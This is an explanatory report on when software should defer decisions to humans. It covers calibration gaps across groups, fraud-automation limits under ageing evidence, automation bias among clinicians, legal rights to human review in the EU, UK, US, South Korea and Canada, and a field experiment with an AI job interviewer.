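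Sometimes checking cannot reveal the right answer. A bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, records whether each simulated payment was fraudulent, including the blocked ones, but real banks have no such record.

### Confidence that is less reliable for some groups

Software can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for a particular group. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested image and text models on five datasets, setting each model to decline a growing share of its least certain cases. Average accuracy on the remaining cases rose every time, but accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose more slowly, fluctuated, or fell.

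When a model judging whether one sentence follows from another declined half of the cases, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 per cent for the worst group and from 77 to 95 per cent for the next-worst. In a task about hair colour in photographs, declining cases lowered the worst group's accuracy. The more confident the model was about members of that group, the more likely it was to be wrong.

One cause is that models learn shortcuts. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube in an X-ray instead of the fluid. It may then confidently clear untreated patients, who have the fluid but no tube, and a confidence threshold will not send them to a doctor.

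Jones and colleagues found that the problem shrank substantially when they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before declining any cases. Declining uncertain cases then improved accuracy for each group. This training requires data on group membership, which organisations do not always have. The models date from 2020, so the gaps may differ in size in current models, but any software that has learned a shortcut can give wrong answers with high confidence in the same way.

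An older remedy is to set a separate threshold for each outcome. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and that separate thresholds then give a better trade-off. An employer might require 95 per cent confidence for an automatic rejection but only 85 per cent for an automatic invitation. This helps if the software is overconfident about rejections in general, but does little if it is overconfident only about rejecting people from one group.

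### How much automation recent evidence can justify

Confidence scores also go out of date. Fraudsters change their methods and recessions change who applies for benefits, but the software still calculates its scores from old cases. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) examines how much a payment company could safely automate if it took the age of its evidence into account.

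In Deng's method, software gives each transaction a fraud score, and the company proposes to approve everything below a certain score automatically. People check a random share of transactions, and the true outcomes arrive after a delay. The method uses these results to calculate a cautious upper estimate of the fraud rate among the approved transactions, and adds an allowance for how much the risk may have grown since the evidence was collected. If the total is above the company's limit, the company must automate a narrower range of scores or send everything to people.

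On one day in the online-payment data, the evidence was 6,643 checked transactions, of which 85 were fraudulent. This gave an upper estimate of 1.906 per cent, just under the 2 per cent limit. The method automatically approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 transactions and sent the other 490 to people, who also checked 308 of the approved ones. Fraud made up 1.48 per cent of the automatic approvals. But the evidence was 15 days old on average. If the company had assumed that risk could grow by even 0.01 percentage points a day, the upper estimate plus this growth would have exceeded 2 per cent, and this range of scores would have failed.

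Deng ran the method on three public datasets: IEEE-CIS (online payments), ULB-Worldline (European card transactions) and Elliptic++ (cryptocurrency transactions). The fraud limit was 2 per cent for IEEE-CIS and Elliptic++ and 0.1 per cent for ULB-Worldline. With no allowance for ageing, the method automated 84.4 per cent of transactions in IEEE-CIS, 67.4 per cent in ULB-Worldline and 81.3 per cent in Elliptic++. People still had to review 24.1, 46.0 and 43.1 per cent respectively, because they also checked some of the automated transactions.

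The next table shows how the automated share fell as the assumed growth in risk increased. The growth is a percentage of the fraud limit, so 2.5 per cent in the online-payment data means 0.05 percentage points a day.

| Assumed growth in risk per period | IEEE-CIS (days) | ULB-Worldline (hours) | Elliptic++ (time steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| 1% of the limit | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
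| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| 5% | 0% | 0.3% | 26.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The columns are not directly comparable because the periods differ in length. There is also no universal point at which automation should stop. Deng had predicted that, under the 10 per cent assumption, the method would send every application in a fourth dataset, of synthetic bank-account applications, to people, but it still automated 99.2 per cent.

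The method's main weakness is that it depends on the allowance being right. Deng proves that past outcomes and current scores cannot establish today's risk without some assumption about how fast it changes, because the same records could occur whether all or none of today's automated approvals were fraudulent. In a stress test where the true risk was slightly over the limit, the method wrongly permitted automation at most 4 per cent of the time with a correct allowance, but up to 61 per cent of the time with an allowance half the correct size. An allowance that was 50 per cent too high cut the chance of permitting safe automation from 29.5 to 1.2 per cent.

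The three main datasets contained real transactions, but Deng simulated the checks and the delays, and no analysts took part. The percentages therefore show how sensitive automation is to old evidence, but they don't estimate what a particular bank would save.

Frequent retraining is a more familiar remedy. Texas refits its scoring engine during each testing period, using human scores for a random sample of that period's answers, and then rescores everything. This is practical because a person can score an essay within days, whereas a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

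### Reviewers who see only the hard cases

Simulations of selective automation usually assume that people judge the cases software passes to them as if the software did not exist. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat hospital patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions. The clinicians first judged three patients without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions, and a few correct ones, with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician.

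For conditions where the AI's predictions were liable to mislead, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when they saw the predictions and 55 per cent when the AI deferred. Deferral brought unnecessary treatment back to the level seen when clinicians worked alone. But they failed to treat 42 per cent of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31 per cent when they worked alone. They may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this.

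An organisation could mix ordinary cases into the reviewers' queue, as Texas does with its random sample, so that reviewers keep a sense of what is normal. This may help, but it is not enough by itself, since half of the AI-assisted patients in the experiment were ordinary cases and the clinicians still undertreated. Experience with such tools may also help. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used them at work and by only 2 points among those who had, but the experienced group also contained more physicians, so experience may not be the reason.

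The number of cases sent to people matters as well as their difficulty. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy patients the radiologists correctly cleared fell from 83 per cent in the early morning to 72 per cent in the late morning. A system trained on the early-morning results to decide which cases to send to people would send these radiologists too many by noon.

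*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models reviewers as warming up and then tiring as referrals add to their workload. Mou and colleagues' system instead tracks whether the reviewer's recent answers were right and sends fewer cases when accuracy drops. It outperformed ordinary learning to defer in tests with simulated reviewers. In a real office, it would need prompt feedback on which of the reviewer's decisions were correct.

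## What the law grants: exclusion of machines, opt-out and appeal

The law can give someone a right to a human decision, however confident the software is. This differs from a confidence threshold, which sends a case to a person because the software may be wrong about it.

The African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have endorsed some form of a right to a human decision, according to *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. Many governments did so in ethics guidelines, which people generally cannot enforce in court. The paper distinguishes three forms of the right: lawmakers can exclude machines from certain decisions, let people opt out in favour of a human, or let them appeal an automated decision to a human reviewer.

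Excluding machines protects even people who don't know their rights, because nobody has to ask for it, but it also binds those who would have preferred the software. An opt-out lets people choose, but only if they know beforehand that the decision will be automated. To appeal, they need to know only the result, though they may have to live with it until a reviewer reaches their case.

France excludes algorithmic decisions from the legal domain, according to *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The US Department of Labor similarly told Michigan that software may not determine fraud. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), which Huq discusses in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score, but not as "the determinative factor"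 in deciding whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision.

### The EU: a ban with exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include its own safeguards.

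In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation that automates a significant decision when no exception applies breaks the law even if nobody objects. The word "right" in the article suggests instead that people have to invoke it, and Huq read it in 2020 as an opt-out of quite general scope.

The case began when a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to question, because the agency would not have made a decision and the lender could not have explained the score. By the same reasoning, a company that sells applicant scores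 to employers could be making automated decisions if the employers reject nearly everyone with a low score, even if a recruiter signs the rejection emails.

Human involvement before a decision can take it outside Article 22, but only if it is meaningful and not what EU guidelines call "a token gesture". According to the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a decision may still count as solely automated if the assessor has no room to consider facts the algorithm lacks. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and an assessor notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. In another, an intermediary that handles insurance claims tells its assessors not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. Those assessors may have all the relevant facts but not be free to act on them.

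Under Article 22, human involvement before a decision can thus make the prohibition inapplicable, and after an automated decision it is a safeguard that the person can request. Under selective automation, the cases that people properly judge fall outside the article, but every significant decision that software makes needs an exception, even if it makes only a few.

People also need to know how a decision was made before they can contest it effectively. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice required an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough.

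### The Digital Omnibus and the AI Act

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The proposal would replace the right in Article 22 with a statement that automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions. It would also let organisations use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier.

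That second change would matter in recruitment. The existing EU guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applicants may need software to sift out unsuitable ones, because it would be impractical for people to do it. An employer with 200 applicants would struggle to make the same argument today. Under the Commission's wording, being able to have a recruiter read all 200 applications would no longer count against the employer.

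Member states resisted the changes to Article 22's structure. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed their apparent removal from an early compromise. A Council of the EU (2026) draft from May restored the wording about a right. Its explanatory text still clarified that software may take a decision that a human could also take, and added that an organisation choosing between equally effective automated systems should use the less intrusive one. A June note from the Council presidency, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), left that part of the draft unchanged.

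The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that it had agreed its negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026), so the 2016 text of Article 22 remains in force.

The EU AI Act regulates systems rather than giving each person a human reviewer. Developers must design high-risk systems, including those used for recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Organisations that use these systems must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The overseers must be able to disregard or override an output and must remain aware of automation bias. The Act doesn't require them to examine every case, so a system may turn someone down without any human having looked at their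 file.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the compromise described in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, they begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced Parliament's approval in June, and Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* reports that the Council adopted the law on 29 June.

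Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in a significant decision, but not a right to have anyone reconsider the decision. It is less clear when this right starts. The Commission proposed delaying the sections that define high-risk systems and set duties for them. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it arguably has little practical effect until those sections start.

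### The UK: automate first, review on request

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, which took effect in February 2026, organisations may automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions. Stricter conditions, close to the old ones, still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records or ethnicity.

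In return, the organisation must tell people about the automated decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. UK law has therefore moved from a ban with exceptions towards a general right of appeal. The employer in the earlier hiring example could lawfully use an automated decision to reject the woman who scored 66, provided it told her so and let her ask for a recruiter to intervene. In the EU, the employer would first have to show that an exception applied.

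A decision counts as automated under the Act if it has no "meaningful human involvement". To judge this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The government can specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful, so the definition may change without a new Act of Parliament.

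### The United States

California has the most detailed American rules on opting out. In 2025 its privacy agency adopted regulations for businesses large enough to fall under the state's consumer privacy law. The regulations cover decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses already using automated decision-making must comply by 1 January 2027.

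The regulations apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, they analyse it with any other relevant information, and they have the authority to change the decision, so a manager who clicks "approve" without opening the file does not count.

A business must let consumers opt out of such a decision unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. The business must explain how to appeal and let the consumer submit supporting information. The reviewer must consider that information and understand the software's output.

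This exception changes who gets a human decision, and when. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications and its software would refuse 3,000 of them. If 5 per cent of the people entitled to each right use it, an opt-out produces 500 human decisions and an appeal produces 150. Most of the 500 would have received a loan anyway. An appeal directs reviewers to people who were refused, but it doesn't help someone who objects to being judged by software. It also requires fewer human decisions, which gives a business that wants to save money an obvious reason to choose it.

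In hiring, a business may not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal. Another California exception covers software that a business uses solely to assess someone's ability to do the job, provided it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The applicant with 66 points might still receive a notice about the software and have a right to learn how it reached its result, but no human would have to reconsider her case.

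Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers important decisions in areas such as employment, lending, housing and insurance. After an adverse outcome, a person can request meaningful human review and reconsideration, to the extent commercially reasonable. The law therefore provides a form of appeal, but no right to opt out of the software beforehand.

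Federal policy has also moved from opt-outs to appeals. In 2022, the White House's nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights proposed letting people choose a human alternative "where appropriate", as the legal scholar Cary Coglianese notes in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. In 2024, a White House budget office memorandum, M-24-10, required federal agencies to provide an opt-out where practicable. Its 2025 replacement, M-25-21, dropped that requirement but kept timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate, for people affected by high-impact AI. Neither memorandum binds private employers or lenders.

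### South Korea and Canada

Since March 2024, South Korea's privacy law has allowed people to refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. They do so after the decision has been made, rather than opting out beforehand. The organisation must then stop applying the decision or have a human process the case again, unless it has justifiable grounds not to. People cannot refuse a decision that rests on their consent, a contract or a statute, but they can still ask for an explanation. These exceptions probably exclude many ordinary loan and job applications from the right to refuse.

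Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making limits automation according to the stakes. A department completes a questionnaire that places a system at one of four impact levels. Software can make the final decision alone at the two lower levels, but a human must make it at the two higher ones, even if the software is more confident or more accurate than the official.

### Why a legal right cannot depend on a lottery

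An organisation that must offer people human review may not have enough reviewers. Laws differ on the grounds on which it can refuse a request.

| Law | What a person can get | Main grounds for denying it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | A human decision, or human intervention after a permitted automated one | Exceptions to the ban; a manifestly unfounded or excessive request | In force |
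| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Human intervention after an automated decision | A manifestly unfounded or excessive request | In force |
| California regulations | An opt-out, or an appeal instead | An exception; a request the business reasonably believes is fraudulent | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Human review of an adverse outcome | Review is not commercially reasonable | Starts 1 January 2027 |
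| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | Human review and appeal | The agency considers it inappropriate or waives the requirement | In force for federal agencies |
| South Korean privacy law | Refusal of the decision or human reprocessing | Consent, contract or statute; other justifiable grounds | In force |
| Canadian directive | A human final decision | The system is at one of the two lower impact levels | In force for federal departments |

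None of these laws caps the number of people an organisation must serve. Colorado's "commercially reasonable" wording gives a business some room to argue that it can't afford every review, and the American federal wording is also flexible, but EU law is much stricter.

Suppose an EU lender relies on the contract exception. Each month, 900 refused applicants ask for human intervention, but the lender's reviewers can handle only 300 cases. The lender normally has one month to act on a request, and up to two more if requests are complex or numerous. The extra time could help it clear a temporary backlog, but this backlog would grow by 600 cases every month.

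A lottery would give each applicant a one-in-three chance of a reviewer. Even if the draw were fair, 600 people a month would lose the human intervention that the GDPR grants to each of them individually. The lender can refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive, but it has to show this for each request it refuses, and one applicant's request does not become excessive because 899 other people also made one.

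The proposed changes to the rule on excessive requests would not solve the lender's problem either. The Council of the EU's May draft addresses abuse, such as making a request and then offering to withdraw it in return for a benefit. Some governments wanted to let organisations refuse a request if they had "reasonable grounds to believe" it was excessive. The Council presidency warned in June that this would affect how people exercise their rights and could lead to more disputes.

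The lender therefore has to hire more reviewers or automate fewer decisions. It could also try to find out why so many people object. If a single faulty rule causes 500 of the refusals, correcting it would help more people than reviewing their cases one at a time. An organisation with small sums at stake might reverse contested decisions without a review if that costs less than paying a reviewer.

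The lender could still draw lots to decide whose case a reviewer opens first, as long as everyone gets a review within the legal time limit. It could also hold a lottery for something the law doesn't require. For example, after giving all 900 applicants a proper human review, it could offer 50 of them a second review by a senior panel.

An organisation can also hold an access lottery before the decision, if software may lawfully decide the cases not drawn and everyone keeps their right to contest the result. An EU employer without an exception could not do this, because each applicant who lost the draw would receive an unlawful automated decision. A UK employer that uses no sensitive data generally could hold one. Any voluntary scheme would still have to comply with discrimination law and any promises the organisation has made, and a public body would need the legal power to run it.

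### A right to a human, or to better software?

Huq argues against a general right to a human decision. His argument covers only government decisions made in large numbers and with enough past data for prediction, such as those about welfare, public hiring and bail. He finds that none of four possible reasons for requiring a human justifies the right: accuracy, participation and reasons, individual consideration, or preventing wider harms to society.

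He proposes instead an enforceable right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". His standard includes due process, privacy and equality as well as calibrated confidence scores. He would keep machines out of decisions that involve moral judgment and decisions where there is no good measure of what the machine is supposed to predict. For example, an employer with no sound measure of job performance should not use software to evaluate its staff.

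One of his examples is Flint, Michigan. In 2018, under pressure from residents who wanted a person in charge, the city stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. It returned the decisions to people, who found far fewer.

Much of the evidence on reviewers, including the study of bail judges, supports Huq's scepticism about human accuracy. But even good software makes mistakes, and his proposal offers less to the people harmed by them. If the software in the earlier benefits example meets Huq's standard, the 18 claimants whose cases it got wrong with high confidence may have no grounds for complaint.

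An appeal could help some of them without a review of every claim. Reviewers see only the cases in which someone has a reason to object, and that person may have information the software lacks. Huq himself describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. One official took the trouble to check and found the error. Whether appeals improve accuracy depends on whether people like Taylor are more likely to appeal than people whose decisions were right.

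Contesting one's own case is also easier than proving that a system is badly calibrated. A claimant can produce a payslip, but would need records of thousands of other people's cases to show that the software is unreliable for people like them. A right to better software would therefore be of little practical use without regulators, auditors or group lawsuits.

Participation and dignity are also arguments for involving a human, and they have little to do with error rates. Participation is the idea that people should be able to explain themselves to somebody who can respond. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that scholars have suggested humans bring qualities such as empathy, conscience and moral ability to a decision, though it admits there may be no clear answer to what makes intervention human.

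Huq replies that dealing with an official can be humiliating. Coglianese, who largely agrees with him, quotes his description of a stranger who quickly ranks a claimant and may dislike them. A machine does not judge people in that way. Huq also expects people to want human contact less as they grow used to automation, and points out that a criminal defendant may find the courts as baffling as any algorithm. Coglianese adds that eBay customers seem satisfied with the company's fully automated dispute process.

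These replies show that human contact does not guarantee dignity, but they don't show that people are wrong to want human contact. If some people feel degraded by a machine and others by an official, that favours an opt-out over excluding machines, because each person can choose. The participation argument depends more on what the technology can do. MiDAS ignored the written explanations of people who said they had made an honest mistake, whereas current language models can read such explanations and respond. A person might therefore influence an automated decision without any human listening, which would meet part of the demand for participation but not all of it.

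In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl concludes that, judged against its aims, from accuracy to dignity, the right in Article 22 "has failed on all counts". Unlike Huq, he mainly wants to change how people are involved. He calls for legal mechanisms before, after and above the loop, in addition to or instead of a human within it. In the hiring example, this might mean giving staff a say in the criteria before the employer buys the software, letting applicants challenge the results, and having a regulator inspect the system as a whole. Such measures could catch a faulty rule that individual reviewers would go on applying, but they would not settle how much help a particular rejected applicant receives.

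Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes further than Huq. She argues that people should sometimes have a right to demand automation, that organisations should sometimes have a duty to provide it, and that the law should sometimes prohibit human intervention. In her view, lawmakers examine AI's failures in isolation when they should compare AI with the humans it would replace on measures such as accuracy, speed, transparency and the ability to trace failures. She also criticises the assumption, which Canada's directive comes close to adopting, that higher stakes always call for a human.

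She cites aviation as a precedent. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if they have accurate instruments and use autopilot, so pilots give up the controls when there is less room for error. She also supports using software to clear old criminal records for people who qualify, because many of them never complete the paperwork.

In the criminal records example, automation gives people something they are already entitled to, and anyone the software misses can still apply by hand. The law can therefore require automatic approvals and still give people a right to have a human review refusals. Banning human intervention in refusals would need much better evidence, because the software alone would have to make fewer harmful errors than the software combined with an appeal process. Even a comparison of accuracy can depend on values, as the Dane County bail trial showed.

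### When the decision-maker is partly a machine

All of these rights assume that one can tell a human decision from an automated one. *The right to human decision* argues that the distinction is not always clear and that hybrid human–AI decision-makers will blur it further. Huq thinks the dispute is about when a human gets involved, not whether one does, because people design and train the software.

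A recruiter might receive a language model's summary of each application, ask the model some questions, write a reason for rejecting a candidate and have the model polish it. The recruiter has the authority to decide and may have thought hard about the case. But if the summary leaves out the candidate's ten years of running a family business, the recruiter never had a chance to consider that experience.

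California's test would depend partly on whether the recruiter analysed relevant information beyond the model's output, and the test in the *SCHUFA* judgment on how strongly the employer relied on that output. Neither test sets a minimum amount of independent human work. Even after an applicant opts out, the person making the decision could use the same model in private. To make the opt-out effective, the organisation would have to specify which tools that person may use and give them access to the original application.

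## Choosing a human before the decision

The applicant who scored 66 could have opted out only if the employer had told her about the option in time and made it easy to use. The employer would then have needed a recruiter who had time for her case, applied the same standard as the software, and did not hold her request against her. An opt-out can fail at any of these points, often without the applicant noticing.

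### From the notice to the result

The employer has to tell applicants early and plainly that software will decide their applications. A privacy policy that mentions possible "automated tools" gives an applicant no reason to expect this, and a notice that arrives with the rejection can only help her appeal. But a clear notice can also reduce the number of applicants. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, found that participation was about a quarter lower when jobseekers were told that AI would do the matching than when they were told that humans would or weren't told who would. Some of those people might have taken part if the notice had also offered a human.

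Once applicants know about the option, they need to be able to use it. An employer can make this difficult by accepting requests only by post, or by warning that a human decision may take months. The default also matters, because under an opt-out anyone who does nothing gets an automated decision.

The human track then needs staff, and demand for it is hard to predict. Suppose an employer interviews 1,000 applicants a week, and each interview by a recruiter takes 15 minutes. The employer needs five hours of recruiter time a week if 2 per cent of applicants choose a human, and 55 hours if 22 per cent do. If it hires enough recruiters for 2 per cent and 22 per cent choose a human, the queue grows by 200 people every week, and the wait gives applicants a reason to accept the software.

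Both tracks should also apply the same standard. If the software invites everyone it scores at 70 or above, but recruiters invite only the best tenth of the people who come to them, many applicants lose their chance of an interview by opting out. If recruiters are more lenient, weak applicants have a reason to opt out and the queue grows. To check whether the standards match, the employer can have the software and the recruiters assess the same sample of applications. Comparing pass rates is less reliable, because people who opt out may differ from those who don't.

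Finally, applicants need protection from being penalized for choosing human review. A hiring manager who sees "requested human review" on a file may assume that the applicant would be a difficult employee or had something to hide from the software. A business in California does not have to offer this choice if it offers an appeal instead.

### An experiment with 70,000 job applications

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested a related choice on real job applicants. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and found 67,056 eligible. A computer then randomly assigned each eligible application to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two.

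The AI, a voice agent called Anna, interviewed applicants by telephone. It followed the same guide as the human recruiters, with questions about experience, career goals and willingness to work shifts, and could add follow-up questions. At the start of the call, it told applicants that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the hiring decision. After the interview, applicants took a test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter then reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to offer a job.

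| Outcome, as a share of all applications in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI interviews therefore led to 12 per cent more offers, 18 per cent more job starts and 17 per cent more people still in work after a month. When Jabarian and Henkel asked the firm's recruiters to predict the results, only 15 per cent thought that applicants interviewed by the AI would receive more offers.

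Later results suggest that recruiters did not make more offers simply because they had become more lenient. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60 per cent of those the AI had interviewed were still employed after a month, compared with 57 per cent of the others. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

One possible reason for the difference is that recruiters often had more information after an AI interview. In the transcripts, half of the AI interviews covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Recruiters also evaluated the applicants they interviewed themselves, so only the AI interviews had a separate interviewer and evaluator. Some of the improvement might come from that separation, which an employer could also achieve with two humans.

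Five per cent of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and 7 per cent because the system failed. In a survey, applicants found the AI less natural than a human interviewer, but those interviewed by the AI were about as willing to recommend the firm to a friend as those interviewed by a human. Gender discrimination was reported by 3.3 per cent of applicants with the AI and 6.0 per cent with human interviewers. Only 14 per cent of the applicants the firm surveyed replied.

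The recruitment firm had no role in the analysis. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

### How many people choose a human

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78 per cent picked the AI interviewer and 22 per cent a human. Nearly everyone in the choice group chose, because the firm followed up with those who had not replied. In remote applications, the AI interviewer made the follow-up call, explained how it worked and asked the applicant to choose between it and a human.

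The setting seems to have mattered. Of the people who applied remotely, 18 per cent chose a human, compared with 31 per cent of those who walked into a recruitment centre, where a recruiter asked them in person. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and someone who has already travelled to an office has less to gain from a telephone interview.

Convenience probably explains part of the AI's popularity. It was available day and night, while a human interview had to fit a recruiter's schedule. Among remote applicants who were eventually hired, the average wait for an interview was 0.6 days with the AI and 1.9 days with a human. But recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to decide after an AI interview, compared with 2.6 days after their own. People who chose the AI for speed may therefore have waited longer for an answer, and they would have needed to know the wait for both the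 interview and the decision to choose well.

Attitudes to AI made a fairly small difference to this choice. Among applicants who answered the survey, 77 per cent of those who expected AI to affect them positively at work had chosen the AI interviewer, compared with 65 per cent of those who expected a negative effect.

The AI conducted the interview, but a human made every hiring decision and applicants knew this, so the 78 per cent figure doesn't show how many people would accept an automated decision. Someone may be content to answer a machine's questions because a person will listen to the recording. Under an opt-out from an automated decision, nobody would listen to it unless the applicant asked. The experiment also can't establish whether software would have chosen better employees than the recruiters did, or how rejected applicants would have felt about being rejected by software. In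 early 2026, Jabarian listed a field experiment on automated hiring decisions as still in the design phase.

People can be much less likely to choose a human when automation is the default. After introducing face recognition at its international terminal in Atlanta, Delta Air Lines said in 2018 that fewer than 2 per cent of passengers were opting out. Those who did could have an employee check their documents instead. The figure comes from the airline and does not show how many passengers knew they could refuse. Boarding also involves a quick identity check that most people expect to pass, so the figure is a poor guide to how many would opt out of an automated decision about a loan or a job.

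The cost of offering human interviews depends on wages as well as on how many applicants choose them. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 in a low-wage country and $6.37 in a high-wage one, while an AI interview costs $1.30 at the lowest of three assumed prices. At that price, if 22 per cent of 10,000 applicants chose a human, the employer would pay about $2,600 more for those interviews than for AI ones in the low-wage country and about $11,200 more in the high-wage one. At the highest assumed AI price, $3.03, human interviews would be cheaper in the low-wage country.

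### What the choice reveals

An employer might learn something about applicants from their choice of interviewer. In *Choice as Signal*, Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi of Florida State University use data from the same experiment to model what happens when it does. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises their results.

In the model, applicants know more about their abilities than the employer does, and they choose the interviewer they expect to make them look better. HCL Review's *AI Adoption as Screening Design*, a longer account of the model, explains that strong applicants may prefer an interviewer who measures ability accurately. Weak applicants may prefer a less accurate one, who is more likely to mistake them for strong applicants.

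In a hypothetical example, an employer has 1,000 strong and 1,000 weak applicants, and two interviewers who give high, middling or low marks.

| Share of applicants who get each mark | Strong applicants | Weak applicants |
|---|---|---|
| High mark from the accurate interviewer | 60% | 5% |
| Middling mark from the accurate interviewer | 30% | 20% |
| High mark from the inaccurate interviewer | 45% | 15% |

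A weak employee costs the employer twice as much as a strong one brings in, so the employer hires applicants with a given mark only if more than two-thirds of them are strong. Middling marks from the inaccurate interviewer are too unreliable to meet that threshold.

Suppose first that the employer randomly assigns half of each group to each interviewer. It hires everyone with a high mark, 525 strong applicants and 100 weak ones. It turns down people with a middling mark from the accurate interviewer, because only 60 per cent of them are strong.

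Now the employer lets applicants choose their interviewer. Seventy per cent of strong applicants pick the accurate interviewer, and 70 per cent of weak applicants pick the inaccurate one. The rest choose for other reasons, such as a convenient time.

If the employer ignores which interviewer each applicant chose, it still hires everyone with a high mark. Strong and weak applicants are both hired more often than under random assignment, because more of them have the interviewer who suits them. The employer hires 30 more strong applicants and 20 more weak ones, but it loses overall because a weak hire costs twice what a strong hire brings in. In Jabarian and Reshidi's model, the employer also makes more hires of both kinds, and applicants gain while the employer loses.

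If the employer uses applicants' choice of interviewer without their knowledge, it can work out that most people who picked the accurate interviewer are strong. It now hires people with a middling mark from that interviewer, since 78 per cent of them are strong. It stops hiring people with a high mark from the inaccurate interviewer, because the share of them who are strong has dropped to 56 per cent. The employer gains a great deal and strong applicants gain as a group, but only 75 weak applicants get jobs. The employer also rejects 135 strong applicants with high marks because they picked the inaccurate interviewer.

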